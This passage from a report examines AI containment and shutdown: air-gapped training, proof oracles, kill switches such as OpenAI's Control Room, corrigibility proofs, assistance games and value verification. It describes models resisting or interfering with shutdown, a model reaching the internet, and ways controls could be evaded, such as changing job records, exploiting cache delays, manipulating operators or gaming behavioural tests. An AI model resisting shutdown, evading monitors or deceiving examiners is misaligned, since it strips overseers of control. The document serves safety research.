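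That is encouraging, but it covers only the gaps those agents could find. OpenAI accepts that future models may find others. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

A complete air gap would cost much more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that it would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted that the extra security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Even partial measures are expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest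 models. OpenAI plans to keep its rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described them.

### Why isolation costs usefulness

The no-internet rule applies to training, but many customers want a connected AI. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. Such an agent can't answer a user's email without access to it. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and other controls as a model gains wider access. Isolation during training gives developers time to examine a model, but they still have to decide whether to trust it before they connect it.

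Even an AI with no connections can affect the world through its answers. If a hospital asks an isolated AI how to cut costs and the managers follow its advice to switch anaesthetics suppliers, the AI has changed what happens in the operating theatre as surely as if it had placed the order itself. The SC Media column *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues that the security boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. By the same reasoning, it must also include people who act on that output, such as the hospital's managers.

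One proposal in the draft standard clearly has this problem. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a powerful model inside the isolated area could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. This would protect the weights well, but if the powerful model were hostile, the weaker models would be carrying out a hostile plan and might be unable to recognise it.

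### Restricting an AI to answers

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an AI that only answers questions, which they called an oracle. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason is that the oracle may be able to manipulate whoever reads its answers.

An oracle can cause trouble even if its only goal is accuracy. Suppose a newspaper asks one what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this month, and intends to print the answer. If the oracle predicts 2%, nobody worries and 2% withdraw, but if it predicts 60%, readers panic and 60% withdraw. Either prediction would come true, so scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't favour the harmless one.

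Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed a remedy, the counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally seals an answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is scored only on sealed answers. Since nobody has seen the sealed prediction, it can't cause a panic, and only the answer "2%" scores well. This works for forecasts, provided the oracle's only goal is a high score. An oracle that had picked up another goal in training could still use the unsealed answers to pursue it.

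Formal proofs don't need that assumption, because a checker can confirm a proof whatever its author wants. A very strict proof oracle could work like this:

1. A person outside writes a theorem in a formal language and sends it in through a diode.
2. The AI looks for a proof and gives any it finds to a proof checker on a separate machine.
3. At a time fixed in advance, the checker sends out a single bit, meaning "proved" or "not proved". The proof itself stays inside.

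The fixed time prevents the AI from sending a message through how long it takes. With one question a day, ten years of answers come to about 3,650 bits, roughly as much as 75 words of English text. The AI can't choose these bits freely, because it can withhold a proof it has found but can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. People should therefore conclude nothing from "not proved", since the theorem may be false, too difficult, or one that the AI chose not to prove. The designers would still have to trust the checker, and the kernel bug in Lean shows that checkers can have errors.

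This nearly escapes the trade-off, but only for a narrow class of questions. A mathematician who learns only that the Riemann hypothesis is true misses the ideas in the proof. Releasing the proof would provide them, but it would also release 17 million lines written by the AI, which could hold a lot of content that nobody has checked for anything except logical validity.

A verified program has to leave the air-gapped system to be useful, and the AI's influence then depends on how much the program's specification leaves open. Every correct program for sorting numbers gives the same output, so if a verified containment layer blocks side effects, the AI has little choice. A specification for a school timetable might require only that no teacher is in two rooms at once. A huge number of timetables satisfy that requirement, and the AI decides which one the school gets. That is probably harmless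 for a school, but a plan for running a power grid could meet every written condition and still leave the grid easy to attack.

An answer can also be correct and dangerous. A method for breaking a widely used cipher is easy to check, since anyone can try it on a message, but confirming that it works makes it more useful to criminals. People would therefore have to choose the oracle's questions carefully.

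Within those limits, a proof oracle could do valuable work on mathematics, software and chip designs while its operators kept it isolated. It couldn't answer email, and it couldn't tell the hospital which supplier to use, because nobody can write that question as a theorem.

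## What a working off switch requires

An AI that answers email has to stay connected, so its operators need a way to stop it if it starts doing harm. The engineers have to build a switch that stops the system whatever the AI does. It would also help if the AI had no incentive to avoid shutdown, because an AI with such an incentive will look for any weakness the engineers left.

### The engineering problem

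The AI must not be able to change the switch. If the stop command is a program on a machine where an agent has administrator rights, the agent can delete it. A circuit breaker in a locked room is safer, though an AI that can write to the person with the key might persuade them not to use the breaker.

Somebody also needs clear authority to use the switch. When OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes. But the automatic stop OpenAI expected didn't happen, and there was confusion over whether to end the run, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that people may also hesitate because they profit from the AI. Governments may want a say too. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts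 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

The switch has to cover every copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta couldn't switch off all the copies. A company that keeps its weights secret has the same problem if someone steals them or the model copies itself to another machine. Programs that the model wrote and started may also keep running after it stops.

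The time from the first harmful act to the halt includes noticing the problem, deciding to stop and carrying out the order. If noticing takes 15 minutes, deciding takes two hours and carrying out the order takes 35 seconds, a faster switch will hardly shorten the total.

Finally, the system needs a safe state to stop in. If an AI is switched off while driving a car at 20 metres per second, something else has to apply the brakes. If it is stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, doctors should still have at least one complete copy they can use. Engineers have to plan for this because the person who presses the button may have no time to work out what the AI was doing.

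### A button or a permission that runs out

With an ordinary off switch, the machine runs until a stop signal arrives, so an AI that cuts the cable or jams the signal can keep running. The alternative is to give the machine a permission to run that lapses unless someone renews it. Some trains have long had a similar control, a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The chips in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would also work this way, with short-lived tokens as the permission.

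Under this arrangement, cutting the cable stops the machine, so to keep running, an AI has to forge a token or persuade the authority to issue one. The authority can stop the AI by issuing no more tokens, but the AI can run until the last one expires. If tokens last an hour, that may take up to an hour.

Shorter-lived tokens stop the AI sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely. If tokens last a minute, a two-minute fault at the authority stops every machine that depends on it, which could be dangerous if some of them run a power grid. An attacker could also cause such a fault. Expiring permission is therefore the better choice where stopping is safe, but it needs a reliable backup controller where stopping isn't. Neither arrangement stops a copy of the model running on ordinary chips that don't check for tokens.

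### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop any model workload on the company's research infrastructure. It involves the researchers' own code for a job, the "inference engines" that run the models on GPUs, and a service that records which jobs may continue:

1. Before a job starts, its code registers with Control Room and receives an ID. Any job that involves AI agents must have an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run.
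2. The job sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses and the engine produces no output.

Output stops at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the system can handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At 100 tokens per second, a model could write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for a short malicious program. The delay is still far shorter than the two and a half hours that the September run continued.

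If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests. The off switch therefore works more like a permission that expires than a button. An AI couldn't keep a job running by crashing Control Room, but it might by changing a stopped job's record to "running". A formal proof could help here, because "a stopped job gets no output after 35 seconds" is much easier to specify than "the AI does no harm".

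Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* why OpenAI put the check in the engines. Many researchers write the code for jobs and often change it, but nearly all model output comes through a few standard routes. A faulty experiment therefore can't skip the check by accident. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also continually searches for models that someone has started outside the system, which would otherwise be a gap.

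Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the company's public services have separate means of taking a model down. When Control Room stops a job, it stops only the model's output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that the job's code keeps running and can continue requesting output, but the engine rejects the requests. If the model had already started a program that deletes files, something other than Control Room would have to stop that program.

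### Why an agent might avoid being switched off

An AI can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot gets 10 points for delivering coffee, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it averages 8 points. If it disables the switch and loses 1 point for the time and effort, it gets 9. The robot therefore disables the switch to make delivery more likely. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

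Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Roughly, shutdown leaves an agent with one possible outcome, while staying on leaves it with many. If we rank 100 possible outcomes at random, shutdown has a 1 in 100 chance of coming top, so most goals favour staying on.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to this argument. The claim that an agent would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe. Feasible technical solutions might remove the problem. And we can't infer much about what a particular agent will do from what most possible goals would favour. The last objection is good because developers don't choose goals at random, and training for obedience could produce a goal that doesn't favour avoiding shutdown.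 But that doesn't mean training has done so. Some leading language models do interfere with shutdown in tests when it would leave a task incomplete, according to a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

### Five conditions for an AI that accepts shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what an AI would have to be like for a shutdown button to work. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In outline, they wanted an AI that meets five conditions:

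- it shuts down when someone presses the button;
- it doesn't stop people from pressing the button;
- it doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- any AI that it creates also obeys shutdown commands;
- the rest of the time, it pursues its normal goal.

A program that does nothing meets the first four requirements, so the fifth is needed to make the AI useful. The second and third, that the AI must not block the button or cause someone to press it, are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an AI expects 10 points from finishing its work. If it gets 3 points for being shut down, it gains by blocking the button. If it gets 12, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

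Stuart Armstrong had proposed a method called utility indifference, which gives the AI exactly as many points as it would otherwise have expected, in this case 10. The AI then gains nothing by blocking the button or by causing someone to press it. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order, so if a wire comes loose and fixing it would lose the AI half a point, the AI will leave it loose. In *New paper* (2014), which announced the work on corrigibility, MIRI acknowledged that nobody had shown that any proposal met all the conditions.

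### The off-switch game

Utility indifference compensates the AI for a press of the button, whereas in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) the press gives the AI information about the human's preferences. The paper models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

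Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Average value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Turn itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time each way | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6 |

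Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, because the human will allow an action if it is good and block it if it is harmful. If the robot thinks the action could be either, it strictly prefers to defer to the human.

A robot can lose its reason to defer when it becomes certain. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, acting gives 10, but deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time gives only 9. With this error rate and these payoffs, the robot stops deferring once it thinks the action has more than about a 95% chance of being good. Not deferring is sometimes the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

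But a robot can also be certain and wrong. If it is sure that an action is worth +10 when the action is really worth −20, it will bypass the person who could have prevented the mistake. The off-switch game gives AI systems a reason to defer only while they are unsure about the right things, and capable systems will probably learn a great deal about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that it depends on five statistics. This makes the choice easier to calculate but doesn't ensure that the robot's beliefs are accurate.

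The game also assumes that the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the human. It is one of a family of models called assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an AI may bypass the switch even when it is well-meaning and the human is perfectly rational.

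In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion program is of an old or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks "shall I run it?" and can say nothing else. On version 1.0 the program is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average value over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

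The human and the AI do better if the AI runs old programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do in the game, so an AI that serves the human perfectly will sometimes bypass the switch. An observer who saw only the bypass couldn't easily distinguish this AI from one with bad intentions.

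If the AI could tell the human which type of program it had, the human could make the right choice every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to report everything it observes can always defer without loss. But partial remedies, such as giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or allowing only short messages, can make the AI defer less often. A highly capable AI may observe far more than it could explain, so it would have to choose what to report, and people would have to trust that choice.

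### Learning from interruptions without avoiding them

An AI can also learn through training to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, and that people carry indoors when it rains.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for sorting indoors and 2 for fetching something from outside, but people interrupt 60% of its trips because of rain, before it earns anything. If the robot learns from the average result, it will estimate that fetching is worth 0.8 points and stay indoors all the time, even though people only wanted it to come in when it rained.

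Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard training method, avoids this problem under suitable conditions. It estimates how much reward each action would lead to if the robot made its best choices afterwards. When people override the robot, the method treats "go indoors" as a different action from "keep fetching", so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate for fetching. The robot keeps learning as though nobody would interrupt it again.

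This solves a problem in training but leaves much of the shutdown problem unsolved. Ignoring interruptions gives a robot no reason to keep the switch working. Nayebi (2025) points out in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that interruptibility doesn't ensure that the AI is honest or that AIs it creates will obey shutdown. The method also applies to agents that learn from many interruptions, whereas an AI that can reason about the future could try to avoid a permanent shutdown it has never experienced.

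### Preferences that don't compare long lives with short ones

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes designing agents that have no preference about how long they run. The central condition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is that the agent may prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long.

Suppose an agent collects coins and can spend one coin's worth of effort on making shutdown less likely:

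| | If shut down early | If it keeps running | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 coins | 7 coins | 50% |
| Interfere | 2 coins | 6 coins | 10% |

An ordinary agent compares the averages, which are 5 coins for leaving the switch alone and 5.6 for interfering, so it interferes. The agent Thornley wants compares only runs of the same length. Leaving the switch alone gives it 3 coins instead of 2 in a short run and 7 instead of 6 in a long run, so it leaves the switch alone whatever the chances of shutdown.

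Having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. Someone who thinks two jobs are equally good will choose whichever pays a pound more. But if they can't rank being a nurse against being a pilot, an extra pound won't settle the choice. If the agent regarded a short run with 3 coins and a long run with 7 as equally good, the chance of an eighth coin in the long run would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. The preferences Thornley proposes for the agent are incomplete, so the extra coin doesn't give it that reason.

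Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this principle in gridworlds, simple games played on a board of squares. Some squares held buttons that delayed shutdown. The researchers scored the agents for usefulness and for "neutrality", which is highest when an agent makes every possible game length equally likely.

The biggest weakness appears when an agent loses nothing by interfering. An agent with no preference about length then has no reason either to interfere or to refrain. In a game with two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent chooses the longer one half the time. Designers could try to ensure that an agent always loses something by interfering, but a very capable AI may find a way to interfere with almost no loss. It is also unclear whether agents that learn such preferences on a small board would keep them in the outside world.

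### A design with a proof of corrigibility

Nayebi's design gives the AI a reason to protect the switch. Nayebi first proves that no single reward summed over time can meet all five of Soares's conditions across the class of environments where shutdown earns nothing, some catastrophes earn positive reward by mistake, and the AI can alter its own reward. This isn't surprising, since an agent there would score more from a catastrophe than from shutdown.

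The proposed AI has five scores instead, in descending order of weight:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or for turning itself off unprompted;
- switch access, which falls if an action changes the chance that the off switch works;
- truthfulness, which is +1 if all the AI's messages are true and −1 otherwise;
- caution, which falls if an action changes how achievable various other goals are;
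- usefulness at the task.

The weights have to be far enough apart that a lower-ranked score can never outweigh a higher-ranked one. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the weights from top to bottom are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting for approval instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to +1, which is worth 20 points. Waiting also leaves the switch working, so the AI loses no points on that score. It could lose at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task, or 19 in all. The AI therefore waits, no matter how much acting would raise its task score.

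Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy for such an AI meets every condition except the one about AIs it creates. This holds even when the AI and the human know different things, which caused trouble in the file-deletion example. A second theorem extends the guarantee to AIs that act over many steps and create other AIs. Its safety bound allows for some error in what the AI has learned.

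With the weights above, and one further constant in Nayebi's conditions set at a half, the single-decision bound is 3.2 times the total error, so an error of 0.01 would allow failures up to 3.2% of the time. That is far too high for catastrophic mistakes, although spacing the weights further apart would reduce it. The error must also stay within its limit for every possible history, including inputs nobody has tested, which nobody can prove for a large neural network. The truthfulness score needs a formal language in which every message is definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover misleading advice in ordinary English.

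Corrigibility alone doesn't make an AI beneficial. An AI could ask before each harmful action and still do great damage if the human always agreed. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes that the human blocks the action whenever shutdown has the higher expected value, and that shutdown does no harm on average. The first assumption is doubtful when someone has to review hundreds of requests an hour. The proof of corrigibility doesn't cover an AI that an attacker has rewritten. Nayebi shows that no general method can determine whether a modified AI will ever break the rules, though an auditor can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

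### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer considers an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. If it can't achieve that, it pursues a second goal, such as being helpful. Conitzer intends this design to stop the AI if it becomes more capable than its developers expected. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had proposed a similar idea.

The AI runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other, with an easy-to-use off switch between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak. The inner one should be just strong enough to hold an AI that isn't dangerous, so that any AI with a worrying ability can get out, reach the switch and turn itself off.

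Developers who worry that an AI might gain unrestricted internet access could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when it visits, and tell the AI about the page. Once the AI could visit any site, it would have a reason to visit that one. To guard against manipulation, they could give the AI access to the off switch if it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the AI's users.

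An AI that seeks shutdown would try to trigger the alarm, which reverses the usual problem with monitoring. But if it can't reach the switch, it might frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their version of such an AI can overcome this danger. Conitzer also worries that the AI might reshape the world to make its shutdown certain, or create other AIs to check that it stays off. Developers can ask for a quick shutdown with few side effects, but they then have to define what "few side effects" means.

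The inner sandbox must also offer a way out for every dangerous ability, including those nobody has thought of. An AI that was good at designing pathogens but bad at puzzles and unable to browse the web would stay inside and keep working. This is probably the most serious objection, because the method is meant for AIs whose abilities surprise their developers.

Developers could defeat the safety valve themselves. If an AI shuts itself down, they lose a valuable system, and they may restart it in a stronger inner sandbox without finding out what went wrong. If they repeat this enough times, the AI could be very dangerous and still unable to reach the switch. Conitzer also imagines a society that depends on such an AI for years, until the AI finds a way to turn itself off. Its operators would need a safe state for everything the AI had been running.

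Conitzer suggests using the shutdown goal alongside other safety methods, as a backup in case they fail. But training may not give an AI the goal its developers intended. A model could behave in every test as if it had the shutdown goal, then pursue something else once it has more freedom. Nayebi's five scores and Thornley's incomplete preferences have the same problem, because the theorems apply only to an AI that actually has those scores or preferences.

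## The case for provably value-aligned AI

If developers could reliably give an AI the preferences that Thornley or Nayebi proposes, they might try to build more than an AI that accepts shutdown. An AI that wanted what people want would have no reason to harm them, so nobody would need to isolate it, check its every action or stand by to switch it off. Some researchers therefore think it would be better to prove that an AI's goals match human values, which is called value alignment, than to prove that restraints work.

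### Why restraints might not be enough

A restraint has to hold everywhere and all the time, because an AI that wants to escape has to succeed only once. If an AI's containment has a 99.9% chance of holding on any given day, independently of other days, the chance that it holds for ten years is under 3%. The AI may also be better at finding weaknesses than the people who designed the containment. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell points out that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, and he compares restricting a superintelligence to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

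Restraints also make an AI less useful, and one company's restraints do nothing about an AI that somebody else runs without them.

The tax comparison fits a rule such as "do no harm", but it is too pessimistic about narrow rules, such as a deletion ban enforced by a containment layer that has been proved correct.

In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) also objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI systems just arrive, like an alien spaceship whose contents people must then make safe. Russell wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction.

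### What "provably beneficial" means

People often state their goals badly. A vacuum cleaner that earns a point whenever it picks up dirt will do best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Russell proposes that machines should have no fixed goal of this kind, and gives three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

- the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible;
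- it starts out uncertain what those preferences are;
- it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell calls a machine built on these principles "provably beneficial" if a theorem shows that people can expect to be better off with it, or at least no worse off. He claims only that such machines can be designed in simple cases, under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". The theorems are about an idealised agent that solves an exactly stated problem perfectly, and nobody has proved anything similar about a trained network.

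### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these principles into an assistance game for two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and the actions open to each player;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state *s*, the human's action *a* and the robot's action *b*;
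- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the human's preferences;
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each value of *θ*;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Only the human knows *θ*, but both players receive the same reward. They try to maximise the expected sum of *γᵗR* over all time steps *t*.

In one example, a paperclip is worth *θ* points to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The robot's prior makes every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if *θ* is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that *θ* is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. On that estimate,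 90 staples are worth 75 points and 50 of each are worth 50 points, so it makes staples. If it sees one of each, its estimate is 1/2. Ninety of either item would then be worth only 45 points, so it makes 50 of each.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. If *θ* is 0.49, making two staples earns 1.02 points and making one of each earns 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 points, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better overall by making one of each, despite earning 0.02 points less at first.

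An assistance game differs from training a robot to copy people. A robot that copied someone's morning behaviour might end up wanting coffee, when its owner only wants it to make some. It also differs from letting people send the robot a reward signal, because the robot could then do best by forcing them to send the highest one. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence about *θ*, and a forced signal provides none, so the robot gains nothing by forcing it.

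Such a robot is beneficial partly because, if doing nothing is one of its options, the best strategy for the pair has an expected value at least as high as any strategy in which the robot does nothing. But this expected value is an average over the prior, so it means little if the prior is badly wrong. If the prior gives the human's real preferences zero probability, the robot can never learn them.

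The players must also understand each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that both players know the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies as if someone could program both players to follow them, and acknowledge that this is "clearly infeasible in reality". For example, a person who makes one of each item out of habit would mislead the robot.

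Earlier work used games with around ten possible settings of the human's preferences or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400. Nobody can solve a game of that size exactly, so a theorem about perfect play doesn't automatically apply to an approximate solution. In 2024 Russell said such systems were still some distance from replacing chatbots.

### An exam for values

An assistance game describes how a machine could learn someone's values but gives no way to check whether it has. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short exam, like a driving test, that people could give to a finished robot. They count a robot as aligned if its behaviour is the best possible according to the human's reward. It is *ε*-aligned if, from every starting state, its total reward is within *ε* of the best possible.

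The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, written *w*·*φ*. Suppose a household robot's features are hours of quiet and hours of cleaning, so that its reward is *w*₁ × quiet + *w*₂ × cleaning. The examiner doesn't know the weights. If the robot prefers one hour of quiet and no cleaning, (1, 0), to no quiet and an hour and a half of cleaning, (0, 1.5), this shows only that *w*₁ ≥ 1.5*w*₂. If it also prefers (0, 2) to (1, 0), then *w*₁ ≤ 2*w*₂. An hour of quiet is therefore worth between 1.5 and 2 hours of cleaning to this robot. Each further answer can narrow this range, and enough of them will determine the ratio of the weights as precisely as needed.

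A robot with both weights at zero would also satisfy these conditions, although it has no preferences and might do anything. Brown and colleagues exclude it by requiring strict preferences, so *w*₁ must be greater than 1.5*w*₂.

The examiner often needs only a few questions, because different weights can lead to the same best behaviour. In a small game where a robot walks across an island, two questions were enough. One checked that the robot would rather reach its goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk further than go through water. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best exams classified every robot correctly, and one of them had six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced an exam that was 72% accurate, which is far too low for a dangerous machine.

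The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward. The human and the robot must share the same features. If the family also cares about privacy and the exam has no feature for it, a robot that films everyone could pass. The robot must also answer honestly, because one that values cleaning ten times as much as quiet could work out which answers the family wants and give those.

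Honesty is the hardest of these to do without. A proof checker can confirm a proof even if its author is dishonest, but no one can check a robot's statement "I prefer quiet" from the statement alone. Watching the robot avoids the need for honest answers, but Brown and colleagues show that observed actions can't establish exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

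They also prove that two specially built test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and human reward. The proof still assumes that the robot is rational, and it also assumes that the examiner can build any environment and read the robot's complete policy in it.

### Are values harder to specify than boundaries?

A rule such as "Write only to files in /work" fits on one line, but nobody can write down everything people value. Supporters of assistance games say the machine learns values from behaviour instead, but its designers still have to specify how behaviour reflects values. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses without meaning to. A robot that assumed people always choose well would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Someone who smokes every day may enjoy smoking or may have failed to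 quit, and a helpful robot would act differently in each case.

Russell thinks that machines will need much better models of human thinking, and that the huge record of human behaviour in books and films will help. Language models have since learned a great deal from that record. But Russell warned in 2024 that systems trained to imitate people may adopt human goals as their own, and gave the example of chatbots that tried to persuade people to marry them.

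Serving several people at once creates a further problem, because they may have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose Alice likes a room at 20 degrees and Bob likes it at 22, and a robot sets the heating midway between the temperatures they choose. If Bob chooses 24, he gets the 22 he wanted. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of strategic behaviour and how far people are discouraged from it when it is also unpleasant for them. For example, Bob would be less tempted to choose 24 if he first had to spend a week at that temperature.

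The basic game also treats *θ* as fixed, but people's preferences change. A robot that served only the preferences its owner had at 20 would be of little use to that person at 60. If it served the owner's current preferences instead, it could do better by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell lists this among the open problems.

Boundaries are much easier to specify when people can name the harm in advance. The advantage shrinks when they want to exclude every kind of harm, because writing a rule that a DNA sequence must be "harmless to people" requires much of the same knowledge as describing what people value.

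### A machine that starts with the wrong assumptions

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to accept shutdown because the order is evidence of what the human wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one programming error can remove that reason. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. The parameter *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

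The faulty robot expects the risky action to be good whatever *θ* is. If the human orders it to shut down, it can explain the order only as a mistake, so it carries on. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

The result improves if engineers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then always ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route where the button doesn't work, it will take it, and the average is negative again.

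A wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong sign. Suppose a robot starts out believing that an action has a one in a million chance of being harmful, and that a shutdown order is 100 times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. The order raises the robot's estimate to only about one in 10,000, which may not be enough to stop it.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will handle shutdown correctly if it can work out the human's values from what it observes, it controls whether it shuts down, the human never asks for shutdown needlessly, and it knows everything else the human has observed. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, a machine that already knows its user's values is also the least likely to need shutting down.

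Designers could respond by making the prior very broad, so that the machine takes every possible set of values seriously. Carey answers that no computer can reason about all of them, so real systems will use approximations, which can also contain errors. Carey recommends adding a small shutdown module, a restraint that supporters of value-aligned AI hoped it wouldn't need. Engineers must be able to verify the module rigorously, and it must work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The value-learning part must also have no incentive to remove it.

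### Different values that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score on a behavioural test may not reveal an AI's values. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves this under three assumptions: examiners observe only a limited set of situations, the AI can respond to cues that it is being tested, and two possible sets of values lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but not elsewhere. No behavioural test limited to those situations can then show which values the AI has.

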